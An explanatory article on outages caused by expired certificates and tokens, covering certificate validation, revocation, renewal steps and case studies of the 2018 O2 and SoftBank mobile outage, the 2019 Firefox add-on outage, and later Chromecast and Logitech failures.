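# Outages caused by expired certificates and tokens

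## How an expiry date stops a working system

Computers use certificates and access tokens to prove their identity and permissions to one another. Nearly all of these credentials have an expiry date. If nobody replaces a credential before that date, the systems that depend on it stop working together, even though the hardware, software and network are all in order. Expired credentials have caused outages in phone networks, browsers and office software. These outages are also relevant to a newer idea for using the same mechanism as a safety device, by letting AI systems run only while an overseer keeps renewing their permission.

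A certificate is a signed file that binds a name, such as a website's address, to a cryptographic public key and states the dates between which it is valid. The website's operator shares the public key and keeps a matching private key secret. Anyone with the public key can check that a message came from the holder of the private key, but not who that holder is. A certificate authority, an organisation whose signature others accept, therefore verifies who controls the name before signing the certificate. *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual verification process for websites. The authority gives the applicant a random value, the applicant puts it in the domain's address records or on a page of the site, and the authority looks for it there. Software can do all of this without a person.

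An access token is a string that a program presents to prove it may use a service, usually for a limited time. Anyone who copies the string can use it. The service that accepts the token generally issues it too. For example, a developer might get a token from a code-hosting site and paste it into a script, which then sends it with every request. The service looks the token up in its records (or, for some kinds of token, checks its signature) and compares the expiry date with the current time.

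### What a verifier checks

The makers of browsers and operating systems install a limited number of roots, which are certificates that the software trusts from the start, because they cannot install the key of every authority in advance. A root signs intermediates, and an intermediate signs the certificates of ordinary websites. The path from a website's certificate up to a root is called the chain. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), known to engineers as RFC 5280, sets out how a verifier should test such a chain and is the standard behind today's web certificates.

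Suppose a browser opens a shop's website. The server sends its own certificate, normally together with the intermediate's, and the browser assembles a chain that ends at a root it already holds. It then works down from the root and runs four tests on each certificate:

1. The signature has to check out against the public key of the issuer above.
2. The validity period has to include the current time.
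3. The authority must not have revoked the certificate, that is, declared it invalid before its expiry date.
4. The issuer's name has to match the name on the certificate above.

The browser also compares the name on the shop's certificate with the address the user typed. If every test passes, it accepts the certificate and sets up the connection. If any certificate in the chain fails a test, the browser refuses the connection, unless a second authority has also signed one of the keys (a cross-signature), which gives the browser another path to try.

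The date test compares the current time on the verifier's own clock with the certificate's start and end fields, which the standard requires in Greenwich Mean Time and to the second. The standard has no way to validate a certificate outside its validity period, so it allows no grace period after expiry. Roots are a partial exception because the algorithm leaves them out of the sequence it tests. An application can choose to be stricter and test them too, which matters when a root expires.

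A certificate's key and name do not change at its end date. Cooper and colleagues define the validity period as the time during which the authority warrants that it will maintain information about the certificate's status. After that period, the issuer no longer vouches for the certificate, though every detail in it may still be accurate. A certificate does not need a meaningful end date. For a device whose certificate should last as long as the hardware, the standard recommends an end date in the last second of the year 9999.

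### Why credentials expire at all

One reason credentials expire is that keys can be stolen. In April 2014, a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, left server operators worried that strangers had copied their private keys. Operators could get new certificates for new keys, but the old certificates were still valid. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explained on his blog ImperialViolet that anyone who had an old key could go on using it (*No, don't enable revocation checking*, 2014). At the time, authorities typically issued certificates for several years. A shorter lifetime, the time from a credential's issue to its expiry, gives a thief less time to use a stolen key. Aas (2015), in *Why ninety-day lifetimes for certificates?*, gave this as the first argument for the short-lived certificates of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority. His other argument was that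 short lifetimes push operators to automate renewal.

A certificate can also go out of date, because it records who controlled a domain name when it was issued. The longer it remains valid, the more likely that record is to be wrong. In 2025, the certificate authorities and browser makers that set the rules for web certificates voted to shorten certificate lifetimes, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) lists this point first among the benefits. When a certificate expires, the authority has to check who controls the name again before issuing another, although the rules let it reuse a recent check for a while.

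Ma and colleagues found over 9 million cases between 2016 and 2023 in which a third party held a valid certificate for a domain it did not control. They attributed more than 300 affected domains per day to stolen or exposed keys, about 1,200 to a change of owner, and 7,700 to customers who had left a hosting or delivery company that still had their key. They also describe a nearly free attack in which someone buys a domain, obtains a 13-month certificate for it, returns the domain for a refund, and waits for somebody else to buy it. They had no data on how often attackers exploit such certificates, though known malicious actors held some. When they simulated capping all lifetimes at 90 days instead of the 398 then allowed, the number of stale certificates fell by 42 to 70%, a range they call optimistic. Help Net Security's *Zombie linkages are keeping expired domains trusted for years* counts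 7,300 certificates that servers were still presenting after a new owner had registered the domain.

Revocation should in principle deal with all of this much faster, but it is difficult to inform the verifier. RFC 5280 describes a method in which the authority publishes a signed list of revoked certificates at regular intervals. A verifier may therefore learn of a revocation an hour, a day or a week late, depending on how often the authority publishes the list. Authorities later added online status services, which a browser can query about a single certificate as it connects. These are quicker, but the browser's designers have to decide what it should do if it gets no answer.

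### Failing closed and failing open

A system fails closed if it does not proceed when a check fails or cannot be completed, and fails open if it proceeds anyway. Browser engineers call these hard-fail and soft-fail, and they settled on soft-fail for online revocation checks.

ImperialViolet explains why browsers don't reject every certificate whose status they can't check. Status servers are sometimes unreachable for harmless reasons, and rejecting the certificate each time would cause random errors across the web. A hotel's login page often needs a certificate, but the hotel's network blocks the server that could confirm it. If browsers rejected certificates they couldn't check, anyone who disabled one authority's status server would also make a large number of websites unreachable. An earlier post, ImperialViolet (2011), describes how an accident could have the same effect. If an authority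 corrupted its revocation database and needed six hours to rebuild it, large parts of the web would be disabled in the meantime.

When browsers fail open, the check stops few attackers. To exploit a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic to the site, and someone who can do that, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, can usually block the status query too. The browser then gets no reply and accepts the revoked certificate. Langley concluded that the check was useless for browsers, but he thought it worthwhile for signed programs, because an attacker who can email someone a file cannot necessarily interfere with their connection.

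That verdict is now partly out of date. Let's Encrypt switched off its online status service on 6 August 2025, mainly because the queries tell the authority which sites people visit (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). It now publishes only lists of revoked certificates. Revocation now works for users of desktop Firefox, which since version 137 has downloaded a compressed record of all known revocations. The downloads total about 300 kilobytes a day, with an update every 12 hours, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. Chrome's equivalent list holds about 1% of revocations by Mozilla's count, some 35,000 out of four million. Ma and colleagues note that many of the tools and libraries that programs use to connect to each other skip the check by default.

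Better delivery of revocations also doesn't help when no one revokes the certificate. An owner may not know that a key has leaked. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) reports that when a hosting platform obtained the certificate and holds the key, the domain's owner generally has no direct way to revoke the certificate.

To check expiry, a verifier compares the date in the certificate with a clock, so there is no message for an attacker to block. The CA/Browser Forum calls the enforcement of validity periods "incredibly reliable", in contrast to status services. A revoked credential keeps working if the verifier never receives the revocation message, whereas an expiring credential stops working unless someone replaces it. Expiry is therefore better than revocation at stopping a thief, but it also stops the system of an honest operator who forgets to renew.

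The same browser can accept a certificate when a revocation check gets no answer but reject one that has expired, because a missing answer is weak evidence and a passed date is a definite result. A person who sees the browser's warning can often click past it, but a program that calls another program usually has nobody to ask, so it stops.

### The steps of a renewal

Renewal means issuing a new credential and putting it into use before the old one expires. Renewing a server's certificate takes at least five steps, and each can fail while the others succeed.

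1. Issue. The authority checks control of the name again and signs a new certificate. This fails if, for example, the domain's records have moved or a firewall now blocks the authority's check. The server and its current certificate are fine, so the site looks healthy.
2. Deliver. The new certificate has to reach every machine that needs it. An operator who once uploaded a certificate by hand to a content delivery network, a company that serves copies of the site from many places, may renew perfectly at home and leave the old copy out there.
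3. Install. The file can land in the wrong directory, arrive without the intermediate that completes the chain, or sit next to a private key that does not match it.
4. Reload. Many server programs read their certificate once, at start-up, and keep it in memory. Until somebody restarts the program or tells it to read the file again, the disk holds the new certificate and visitors get the old one.
5. Verify from outside. Only a fresh connection from another machine shows what users receive. A monitoring script that inspects the file on disk will report success in the case just described, and one that connects to a single server out of ten can miss the other nine.

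Encryption Consulting, a firm that advises on certificates and so has an interest in the subject, singles out the case where an operator obtains the renewed certificate but never deploys it. A log entry confirming that the certificate was issued shows only that the first step of renewal is complete.

Replacing a token involves similar steps. An engineer creates a new token and then has to replace the old one everywhere it is stored, in scripts, configuration files and other companies' systems. The hard part is often remembering all those places.

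### A fault with a date on it

Every copy of a credential has the same expiry date, so all the servers that share it, including spares, are rejected from the same second. Most other faults reach machines at different times. Disks wear out one at a time, and a bad software release often reaches some machines before others, so a spare can take over or engineers can go back to the previous version. When a credential expires, engineers who look for a change made that day find none, and reinstalling the previous version brings back the same certificate with the same date.

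In practice, parts of a system may fail at slightly different times. Clocks on different machines disagree, and most software checks a certificate only when it opens a connection, so connections that are already open may survive for a while. A restart, the usual first remedy, can then make things worse by closing them. Even so, expiry differs from almost every other fault because anyone who checked could have known months earlier when the failure would happen.

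The renewal margin is the validity left on a credential when its next renewal is due, and it determines how long a system can keep working after a renewal fails. Suppose a 90-day certificate is issued on 1 January 2026 and software is set to renew it at day 60, which is 2 March. The certificate expires on 1 April, so the margin is 90 − 60 = 30 days. If the renewal fails, the old certificate keeps the site up for those 30 days, during which the operator has to notice the failure, find the cause and repair it. Software that retries daily gets about thirty attempts. With this margin, a six-hour breakdown at an authority has no effect on the site, although the same breakdown would disable much of the web under fail-closed revocation checks.

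Retrying a failed renewal does not help when the cause is permanent, and the cause can arise long before the first failure. Suppose an engineer tightens a firewall rule on 10 January and blocks the certificate authority's check. Nothing happens for 51 days because no renewal is due. Renewals then fail silently for another 30 days, until the certificate expires. The site goes down 81 days after the firewall change, by which time few people will connect the two.

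Shorter lifetimes reduce this margin. Let's Encrypt still issues 90-day certificates by default, a lifetime it originally chose as short enough to encourage automation and long enough to manage by hand, but it now also offers six-day certificates (*Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*). A six-day certificate renewed at the same two-thirds point has a margin of two days, which is shorter than a long weekend. A contributor to the Let's Encrypt forum thread *90 day expiration* describes the choice of lifetime as a compromise made mainly with uptime in mind: "An admin should have an opportunity to fix an issue." Operators have that opportunity only if they monitor renewals, because customers complain after the certificate has expired.

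## Ericsson's expired certificate and the O2 and SoftBank outages of December 2018

Operators can monitor only the certificates they know about. On 6 December 2018, a certificate expired inside software from Ericsson, a Swedish maker of telephone network equipment, and mobile data stopped on O2 in Britain and on SoftBank in Japan. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018), published that afternoon, traced the fault to two versions of one product, the SGSN-MME. It identified an expired certificate as the main issue and said that a full analysis was still in progress. The update did not say how many countries had lost service, but SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) reported that, according to Ericsson, the same software had failed at carriers in 11 countries.

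The expired certificate was part of Ericsson's software, so the outages did not happen because O2 or SoftBank forgot to renew something. Nobody had told either operator that the certificate could stop its network.

### What the SGSN-MME does

SGSN-MME stands for Serving GPRS Support Node – Mobility Management Entity. Ericsson's product combines two functions. The SGSN manages data connections on 2G and 3G, and the MME manages them on 4G. When someone switches on a 4G phone, the nearest base station passes the phone's request to an MME. The MME looks up the subscriber in a database, checks the SIM card, records the phone's approximate location and instructs other parts of the network to open a data connection. It updates the location as the phone moves. Web pages and videos on 4G do not pass through the MME, but a phone that cannot register with one cannot get a 4G data connection.

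A large operator has thousands of base stations, so a broken one affects only a neighbourhood, but they all depend on a much smaller number of these control nodes. SoftBank kept its MMEs, which it calls 4G switches, in an eastern and a western centre that backed each other up. This protects a network if one centre burns down or loses power, but it didn't help here because every switch in both centres ran the same software with the same certificate.

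SoftBank later explained to Japan's communications ministry how the expired certificate had brought the switches down. A health monitor inside each switch collected data about the switch's load and users over an encrypted connection secured by the certificate. When the certificate expired, the connection failed and the monitor stopped receiving data. The switch treated this as a serious system fault and restarted itself. Restarting could not fix the problem because the certificate was still expired.

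The switches could carry calls and data without this certificate, as the previous version of the software did not contain one. The outage occurred because the connection failed closed, and then the switch did too. Afterward, SoftBank and the developer began sorting the faults that a switch can detect by whether they threaten the service. Those that do would still trigger a restart, while the others would only raise a warning.

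### Two recoveries

The most detailed account of the British outage is Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019), the communications regulator's decision on O2's conduct. O2's 2G, 3G and 4G data services failed at 04:30, when the certificate expired. O2 had its major incident team at work by 04:50, but then took about 12 hours to identify a successful fix. It restored 2G and 3G data by 21:30, and 4G between 23:30 and 03:12 the next morning.

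The certificate expired at the same moment in Japan, 13:30 local time, according to *電気通信事故検証会議（第６回） 議事要旨* (2019), the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' minutes of a meeting at which outside experts questioned SoftBank. The ministry said the outage affected about 30.6 million lines for 4 hours and 25 minutes. The two recoveries compare as follows, in British time.

| Event (GMT) | O2 | SoftBank |
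|---|---|---|
| Certificate expires | 04:30 | 04:30 |
| Service fails | 04:30 | 04:39 |
| Operator has a fix | about 16:30 | by 07:22 |
| First services return | by 21:30 (2G and 3G) | 08:35 (western Japan) |
| All services return | 03:12 next day | 09:04 |
| Total | 22 h 42 min | 4 h 25 min |

SoftBank's whole network was running again about seven hours before O2 had a fix for the same fault in the same supplier's product.

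SoftBank's engineers were receiving alarms from base stations and other equipment all over the country, but the alarms did not show which machine had failed first. The engineers began with the transmission lines that the two centres shared, partly because staff had worked on the network that day and this work, which was unrelated, seemed the most likely cause. They spent 19 minutes disconnecting transmission equipment, which changed nothing, and did not identify the 4G switches as the source until 2 hours and 15 minutes after the failure.

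According to the ministry's *ＩＰネットワーク設備委員会（第45回） 議事概要* (2019), the minutes of a committee on network equipment, Ericsson told SoftBank that foreign operators had the same symptoms at the same time. A little later it emerged that only operators using one particular software version were affected. SoftBank's engineers did not yet know the cause, but they could see from this that a different version would probably work, so they put the old one back on every switch. They confirmed the cause after service had returned.

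Going back to an earlier version of the software worked for SoftBank because Ericsson had added the certificate only in the newer version, as part of an extension requested by someone other than SoftBank. Usually the earlier version contains the same certificate. SoftBank still had the old software because it routinely stores several past versions. Hiroshi Esaki, a member of the committee, said he had heard that other operators had not kept theirs. He did not name them, and Ofcom's decision does not describe O2's fix, so a missing backup is only a possible explanation for the longer outage in Britain. Ofcom attributes the 12 hours to the unusual nature of the fault.

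Identifying the fix took about half of O2's outage, and restoring service in stages took the rest. When a control node comes back after a long failure, millions of phones try to register at once, which can overload the node or its neighbours and bring them down again. Ofcom accepted that the stages were necessary for this reason. The staged restoration affected some calls and texts while O2 was bringing data back. O2 had said on the day that voice calls were unaffected, though customers told reporters otherwise.

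Such an overload happened in Japan when 4G failed and so many SoftBank customers' phones switched to the older 3G network that it also became hard to use. 3G still carried emergency calls, with some delay, according to Hitoshi Aida, who chaired the committee.

### How many people lost service

Ofcom counts 25 million direct O2 customers, while press reports such as iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* give 32 million. Both figures are right, because the larger one includes customers of other companies that sell mobile service under their own names over O2's network. O2 (2019) reported 25 million users of its own for 2018, and 32.6 million including those of giffgaff, Tesco Mobile, Sky Mobile and Lycamobile. Ofcom mentions these companies' customers but does not add them to its total.

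The figures count connections and show little of how the outages affected people. BBC News' *O2 disruption* quotes a plumber who could not reach his customers or use his satnav, and another whose engineers had to stop work. The outage also disrupted bus timetable services. In Japan, people could not pay with their phones in shops, and crowds went to SoftBank's stores for help.

### A hardcoded certificate

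Operators can normally look up a certificate's expiry date. Ericsson's certificate was hardcoded into the software, so customers could neither read its date nor replace it without new software. It expired in December 2018, and no one had planned a renewal.

Ericsson may not have known the expiry date either. In a 2019 report on the year's telecoms accidents, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications found that only a subcontractor of the equipment maker, and not the maker itself or the operator, could view the certificate.

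Both operators had tested the software before they accepted it. SoftBank told the committee that its engineers usually try out the new functions, confirm that the old ones still work and put the system under load. They run these tests with the current date, when the certificate is still valid, so the tests do not detect that the software will stop in nine months. Ofcom likewise concluded that O2's acceptance tests were robust but not designed to find an error of this kind in a supplier's development process.

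Installing new software gradually gives an operator a second chance to catch a fault. SoftBank updated its switches over about six weeks, from 14 March to 26 April 2018, running the old and new versions side by side. If an ordinary bug had appeared in those weeks, the switches still on the old version could have kept working. The certificate expired more than seven months after the last switch was updated, when none still ran the old version.

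Engineers would have caught the problem by setting the clock on a test system forward to the last day on which they expected to use the equipment. Any certificate that expires sooner will fail in the laboratory, and because it stays expired, any test date after the expiry will do. SoftBank made this test compulsory on 10 December, four days after the outage. Members of the committee warned against expecting too much of it. Aida correctly pointed out that software can also go wrong at one particular instant, such as a leap second or a time chosen by an attacker, and that moving the clock forward will find such a fault only if the tester happens to pick the same instant.

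The accident review also discussed whether the certificate should have lasted longer. One expert said that no outside authority had issued it, so nothing required a short lifetime, and a long one would have avoided the outage. The expert supposed that the engineer who chose the date had not given it any thought. Another comment was that no lifetime is correct and the important thing is to keep track of renewals. The first view is stronger for this certificate, because nobody outside the subcontractor could keep track of it and the year-9999 end date that RFC 5280 provides for devices would have suited it. However, if the equipment had stayed in use beyond a later end date, a longer lifetime would only have delayed the failure.

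In Everything Sysadmin's *Was the root cause of the O2 outage really an expired certificate?*, the system administrator Tom Limoncelli objected to calling the certificate the root cause. In his view, no failure has a single root cause, only contributing factors. He listed seven that could equally be called the root cause, including that nobody monitored the expiry, that the supplier had not documented all the maintenance its product needed, and that people do renewals badly because they are so rare.

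The official findings support part of his list. The operators could not monitor the expiry date, and Ericsson had not told O2 about the certificate. His points about clumsy or infrequent renewal fit less well, because no renewal took place. Investigators also found three factors he did not name. The switches restarted themselves over a fault that need not have interrupted service, the backup centre had the same defect, and the logs that might have shortened the search for the cause were inside the switches that had stopped. The expiry triggered the failure at 04:30 but does not by itself explain why a country lost its mobile data for most of a day. If any one of these three factors had been absent, the same expiry would have done less harm.

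### Who was responsible

At the time, section 105A(4) of Britain's Communications Act 2003 obliged network providers to do whatever was appropriate to keep their networks available, as far as they could. Ofcom's *Investigation into Telefónica UK Limited’s compliance with section 105A(4)* (2019) examined whether O2, whose legal name is Telefónica UK, had done so. Ofcom opened the case on 22 February 2019 and closed it on 1 November without finding a breach.

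Ofcom's guidance says that a provider "cannot contract out of its statutory obligations" and has to keep checking work that others do on its behalf, so O2 could not defend itself just by blaming Ericsson. The decision therefore depended on what O2 had done to control its supplier. O2 had a contract that set conditions for testing and accepting the software, test procedures that Ofcom considered robust, and named people responsible for identifying risks. Nobody had told O2 about the hardcoded certificate, so it had no reason to look further. Ofcom concluded that additional precautions against this particular failure would not have been technically or commercially feasible beforehand, and it considered O2's response on the day appropriate.

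The claim about feasibility is the weakest part of this reasoning. If SoftBank could introduce a future-date test within four days, the test was technically feasible before the outage too, and the operators had just not thought of it. Ofcom's argument is stronger where it refers to the state of the art in the industry, which European law required it to consider. By that standard, O2 was no worse than its peers. The Japanese ministry inspected the country's three large mobile operators after the outage and found that they tested new software carefully and in stages, but urgently needed a way to manage certificates they could not see.

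The duty in section 105A(4) applies to network providers, and Ofcom's decision contains no verdict on Ericsson. O2 had that duty but did not have the information, which was available only to companies the duty did not cover.

Ofcom's remedy is to make operators ask. It now expects a provider to show that it has sought specific assurances from its suppliers on these points:

- The supplier has suitable policies for putting certificates into its products and managing them.
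- For critical software, the supplier monitors whether its developers follow those policies throughout development.
- The supplier documents any exceptions, and people at the right level review them.
- The supplier has carefully tested how the software handles certificates.

Ofcom has also added questions about certificates and their expiry to its regular security and resilience checks on providers. It described O2's failure as unprecedented, but an operator could hardly describe the same failure that way if it happened again.

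Japan's ministry dealt with SoftBank more sternly. In a formal letter of guidance, *電気通信事故に関する適切な対応及び報告について（指導）* (2019), it noted that this was SoftBank's third serious accident in 2018 and told the company to clarify who decides what in an emergency, improve its contacts with suppliers and explain the failure to its competitors. In July 2019 the ministry revised its safety standards for the whole industry. Under the revised standards, operators ordering important software should require the supplier not to hardcode certificates that expire, so that the operator can check the expiry dates at any time. Operators should also keep several old versions of such software and test new software with future dates.

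These standards are recommendations, but they go further than Ofcom's on how an operator finds out when a certificate expires. A supplier's assurance is reliable only if the supplier knows the expiry date, and the Japanese findings suggest that Ericsson could not have looked it up if O2 had asked. An operator that can read the date itself does not have to rely on the supplier. SoftBank demanded this ability from Ericsson and by 31 January 2019 had software whose certificates it could check and renew.

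SoftBank also bought reserve switches from a second manufacturer and had them in place by the end of June 2019. Masato Uchida, who sat on the same committee as Esaki, accepted that this would have helped in December 2018 but warned that a network with two kinds of switch is more complicated to run, which creates other risks.

### What the outage cost

O2 credited customers on monthly contracts with two days' subscription, about £1.30 on a £20 plan. Pay-as-you-go customers got 10% extra on a top-up in the new year, and those who bought data for mobile broadband devices got 10% off. Anyone who had lost money through the outage had to claim separately, according to MoneySavingExpert (2018), and many of the companies that use O2's network planned their own compensation.

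How much Ericsson paid O2, if anything, is much less certain. ITPro's *O2 outage* reported that O2 would seek tens of millions of pounds. *O2 to seek compensation from Ericsson over UK outage* (McCaskill, 2018) repeated a *Daily Telegraph* claim that the total bill could reach £100 million. Both reports date from the days after the outage and describe what O2 was expected to demand, so neither is evidence of a settlement.

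O2's results for 2018 mention neither the outage nor a payment from Ericsson. They show that profit before depreciation grew by 23.9% in the fourth quarter, or by 16.1% without "non-recurrent events". A payment from Ericsson could explain the gap, but O2 does not name the events, and they could equally have occurred in the fourth quarter of 2017, which it used for comparison.

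## Firefox add-ons in 2019 and other expiries inside shipped products

Ericsson's hardcoded certificate stopped equipment run by telephone companies, which had engineers on duty and a supplier to call. When a certificate expires inside a browser or a household gadget, the maker has to repair millions of copies remotely, for owners who have mostly never heard of certificates. Each product has to receive the repair over the internet and accept it. An expiry can also break this update process, as owners of Chromecasts and Logitech mice found in 2025 and 2026.

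### How Firefox lost its add-ons

Add-ons are small programs, mostly by outside developers, that extend the Firefox browser, for instance by blocking advertisements. In 2019 Firefox had more than 15,000 add-ons, and about 40 to 50% of its users had at least one, according to Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*. Since 2015 Firefox has required Mozilla's signature on every add-on, because malicious ones had become a serious problem.

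Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), written by Eric Rescorla, then Firefox's chief technology officer, explains how add-on signing works. Firefox comes with a root certificate for add-ons, whose private key Mozilla keeps offline in a tamper-resistant device. Every few years Mozilla uses the root to sign an intermediate certificate. For each add-on, its signing service creates a separate certificate, signs it with the intermediate's key and includes the certificate chain in the add-on. Nearly all add-ons shared one intermediate, which expired early on 4 May 2019. (Mooney puts the expiry at midnight UTC, Rescorla at just after 1 a.m., about when Mozilla noticed.) Firefox could then verify almost no add-ons, and the expired certificate was on every affected user's computer.

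Firefox rechecks add-ons only about every 24 hours, at a time that differs from user to user, so some people lost their add-ons immediately and others much later. If the checks were spread evenly over the day, roughly one browser in 24 was affected each hour. Unlike O2 and SoftBank, Mozilla therefore had a chance to protect the remaining browsers before their next check.

Saint-Andre and Miller (2019) report in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* that Mozilla had known the intermediate certificate's expiry date since issuing it two years earlier, and had already generated a replacement. The teams that ran the signing system saw no danger because they thought Firefox ignored the dates on signing certificates. This was true only of add-ons' own certificates, whose dates Firefox had stopped checking after an earlier outage. The library that verified the chain still checked the intermediate's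 dates. The library's maintainers were not responsible for how Firefox used it, and the testers did not know to test for an expiring intermediate. The earlier outage may have been the one in May 2016 that Stransky (2016) recorded in a Red Hat bug report, when an expired certificate disabled Firefox add-ons.

The people who ran the signing system already knew the expiry date, so a calendar reminder, the usual remedy for expired certificates, would not have prevented this outage. A test with the clock set forward, like the one SoftBank had made compulsory five months earlier, would have shown them that their belief was wrong. Saint-Andre and Miller recommended such tests afterwards.

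### A repair sent through a channel for experiments

Users reported the failure on Twitter and Reddit, and Mozilla assembled a team at about 01:00 UTC. The team stopped signing new add-ons. By Mooney's account, about six hours after the expiry it released a small emergency change that delayed browsers' next check. If the checks were evenly spread, about a quarter of browsers had already been affected by then.

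The engineers worked on two fixes in parallel. One was to release a version of Firefox that checked certificates against a different date. The other, which they used, was to give the browser a new intermediate certificate without changing the add-ons. The more obvious repair was to sign every add-on again with a new certificate, but the signing service could not do that quickly for 15,000 add-ons, and people who had installed add-ons from outside Mozilla's site would have had to download new copies by hand.

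Mozilla issued a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one but a later end date. Because the key was the same, the existing signatures on the add-ons' certificates matched the new intermediate too. Firefox builds a chain by starting from the add-on's own certificate and looking for one with the issuer's name among all the certificates available to it, including ones that did not come with the add-on. It could therefore reject the path through the old intermediate and reach the root through the new one. Cross-signatures between certificate authorities rely on the same behaviour.

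Issuing the certificate took hours because an engineer had to drive to the secure site where Mozilla keeps the root's key, and because the first attempts, which each took an hour or two to test, did not produce exactly the right certificate. The replacement that Mozilla had generated earlier may have been unsuitable because it had a new key, which would work for future add-ons but not for those already signed.

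Mozilla installed the new intermediate through Normandy, its system for sending experiments, called studies, to Firefox users. Normandy delivers a special kind of add-on that can change the browser's own certificate store. This add-on also needed a valid signature, so Mozilla signed it with the new certificate. The add-on installed the intermediate and made Firefox recheck the add-ons it had disabled. Mozilla began sending it at 09:44 UTC, less than nine hours after the team had started work, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours later.

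Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) gives speed as the reason for choosing this channel. Browsers contacted Normandy every 6 hours, but Balrog, another of Mozilla's update systems, only every 12. The choice left out several groups:

- People who had switched off studies or telemetry, the usage data that Firefox sends to Mozilla. Normandy required both, and Rescorla admitted that he had studies switched off himself.
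- Users of Firefox for Android, which had no studies.
- Users of some versions of Firefox that other organisations had built from Mozilla's long-term support release, unless they had opted in to telemetry.
- People on networks that intercept encrypted traffic, as some employers' do. Firefox accepts only particular keys when it installs add-ons this way, and the intercepting equipment presents a different one.
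- Users of very old versions, which Normandy could not reach at all.

Mozilla put the new intermediate certificate into ordinary Firefox releases for most of these people, and told those with very old versions to upgrade. It issued eight versions of the add-on and six releases in all, the last on 24 May. Some were fixes for older versions of Firefox, but others repaired defects in earlier fixes, which Mozilla had tested less thoroughly than it would have liked. Some users also lost data that their add-ons had stored.

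Some people who had refused telemetry turned it on to get their add-ons back, so Mozilla received data that they had not wanted to share. To respect what users might have intended, Mozilla promised in *What we do when things go wrong* (2019) to delete all users' telemetry and study data for 4 to 11 May. The deletion also destroyed legitimate data, and the emergency disrupted other studies. Mozilla concluded that it needed a fast update channel that did not depend on telemetry or studies.

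### What Tor Browser users lost

Tor Browser, a modified Firefox for anonymous browsing, comes with an add-on called NoScript. The add-on blocks JavaScript, code that web pages run in the browser and that attackers can use against visitors. Tor Browser's higher security levels depend on NoScript. On 4 May, the Tor Project announced in *NoScript Temporarily Disabled in Tor Browser* (gk, 2019) that Mozilla's mistake had disabled the add-on and that these levels no longer worked.

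An anonymous user who tried the browser with the security setting on high found that JavaScript was still running, which led to the bug report *NoScript disabled, fails open!* (cypherpunks, 2019). Firefox failed closed by refusing an add-on it could not verify, but that add-on's job was to block things, so the browser as a whole failed open. Whether refusing a component is safe therefore depends on what that component does.

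The Tor Project's temporary workaround was to switch off the signature requirement. Some readers objected that this taught people to disable a security check. One suggested turning off JavaScript instead, which would have restored the protection but broken many websites.

Mozilla distributed its first fix through studies, which are disabled in Tor Browser, as a user pointed out in the Tor Project's *Re-enable NoScript after Mozilla bug #1549078* (2019). Tor Browser users therefore had to wait for a new version of the browser. People who care about privacy were the most likely to have disabled studies, and some of them had the most to fear from the outage.

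### When the expiry breaks the way to repair it

Mozilla could repair Firefox in 2019 because the root was still valid, so every browser that received a new intermediate signed by it would accept it. On 14 March 2025, a root expired too, and Firefox, unlike old Android phones, enforced the expiry. Mozilla's *Update Firefox to prevent add-ons issues from root certificate expiration* told users that they would lose their add-ons, some copy-protected video and the features that rely on remote updates unless they installed a newer version of the browser containing a new root. Those features include the lists of malicious add-ons and revoked certificates, so an old browser also became less safe.

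This time Mozilla had prepared for the expiry. It had put the new root into Firefox 128 and an update of its long-term support release, and it warned add-on developers four days ahead in *Root certificate will expire on 14 March* (2025). But on 19 March Mozilla reported a bug that broke some older extensions even in updated browsers. One commenter's organisation still used Firefox 51 because several of its applications needed plug-ins for that version. The expiry gave such users a deadline for replacing software that otherwise worked.

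On 9 March 2025, five days before that root expired, the second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio stopped working. These small devices from 2015 play video or sound from a phone on a television or loudspeaker. Anyone who tried to use one saw a message that the device was untrusted, according to 9to5Google's *[Fixed] Chromecast (2nd gen) and Audio can’t Cast in ‘Untrusted’ outage* (2025).

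A Chromecast has to prove to the phone's app that it is genuine. The certificate behind that proof had expired, according to an analysis by the software engineer Tom Hebb, relayed in Slashdot's *As Chromecast Outage Drags On, Fix Could Be Days To Weeks Away*. Unofficial apps such as VLC, which skip the check, still worked. The certificate was valid for ten years, whereas the one in earlier Chromecasts is valid for twenty. Google never named an expired certificate as the cause in its public updates.

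Many owners tried a factory reset, but on 10 March Google (2025) told them not to. A Chromecast that was still on the home network could download the firmware fix that Google began sending on 13 March. A reset device had to go through setup again before it could connect, and the app would not set up a device it did not trust. Google therefore had to update the app as well, and that update reached all users only on 20 March. Meanwhile, some owners could get through setup by turning their phone's date back to 8 March, a workaround from Android Authority's *Here's how you can fix Chromecast authentication errors before Google does* (2025).

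Logitech's Options+ and G HUB, which people use to customise the company's mice and keyboards, stopped working on Macs in January 2026 because a certificate had expired. According to a Reddit comment reported by PC Gamer, it expired on 6 January, five years after it was issued. Logitech (2026) offered a patch on 8 January, but customers had to find and install it themselves because the certificate had also affected the programs' updater, the company explained in a statement quoted by Cult of Mac. Some users had meanwhile removed and reinstalled the software, which did not help and, Logitech warned, could erase their settings.

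An updater that depends on a certificate can replace it only while it is still valid, so any automatic repair has to happen within the renewal margin. Logitech could have sent customers a new certificate without their noticing on 5 January, but three days later each of them had to find a web page to get the fix. A grace period for the product is of little use unless it also covers the updater.

A maker can keep an expired credential from blocking its own repair by giving the updater a separate credential that expires later, or another way to verify the repair. It also has to test the updater with the clock set forward, because testing only the main program would miss the problem. The Chromecast case shows that the setup process needs the same test, since a device that has lost its settings may have to go through setup before it can receive an update.

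### Signatures that outlive their certificates

Signed software can keep working after its signing certificate expires if it carries a secure timestamp, which is a signed statement from an independent service that a particular signature existed at a particular time. The developer signs a program and sends the service a digest of the signature, a short string computed from it. The service adds the time, signs the result and returns this timestamp, which the developer attaches to the program. Years later, a verifier can check whether the certificate was valid when the developer used it rather than whether it is valid today.

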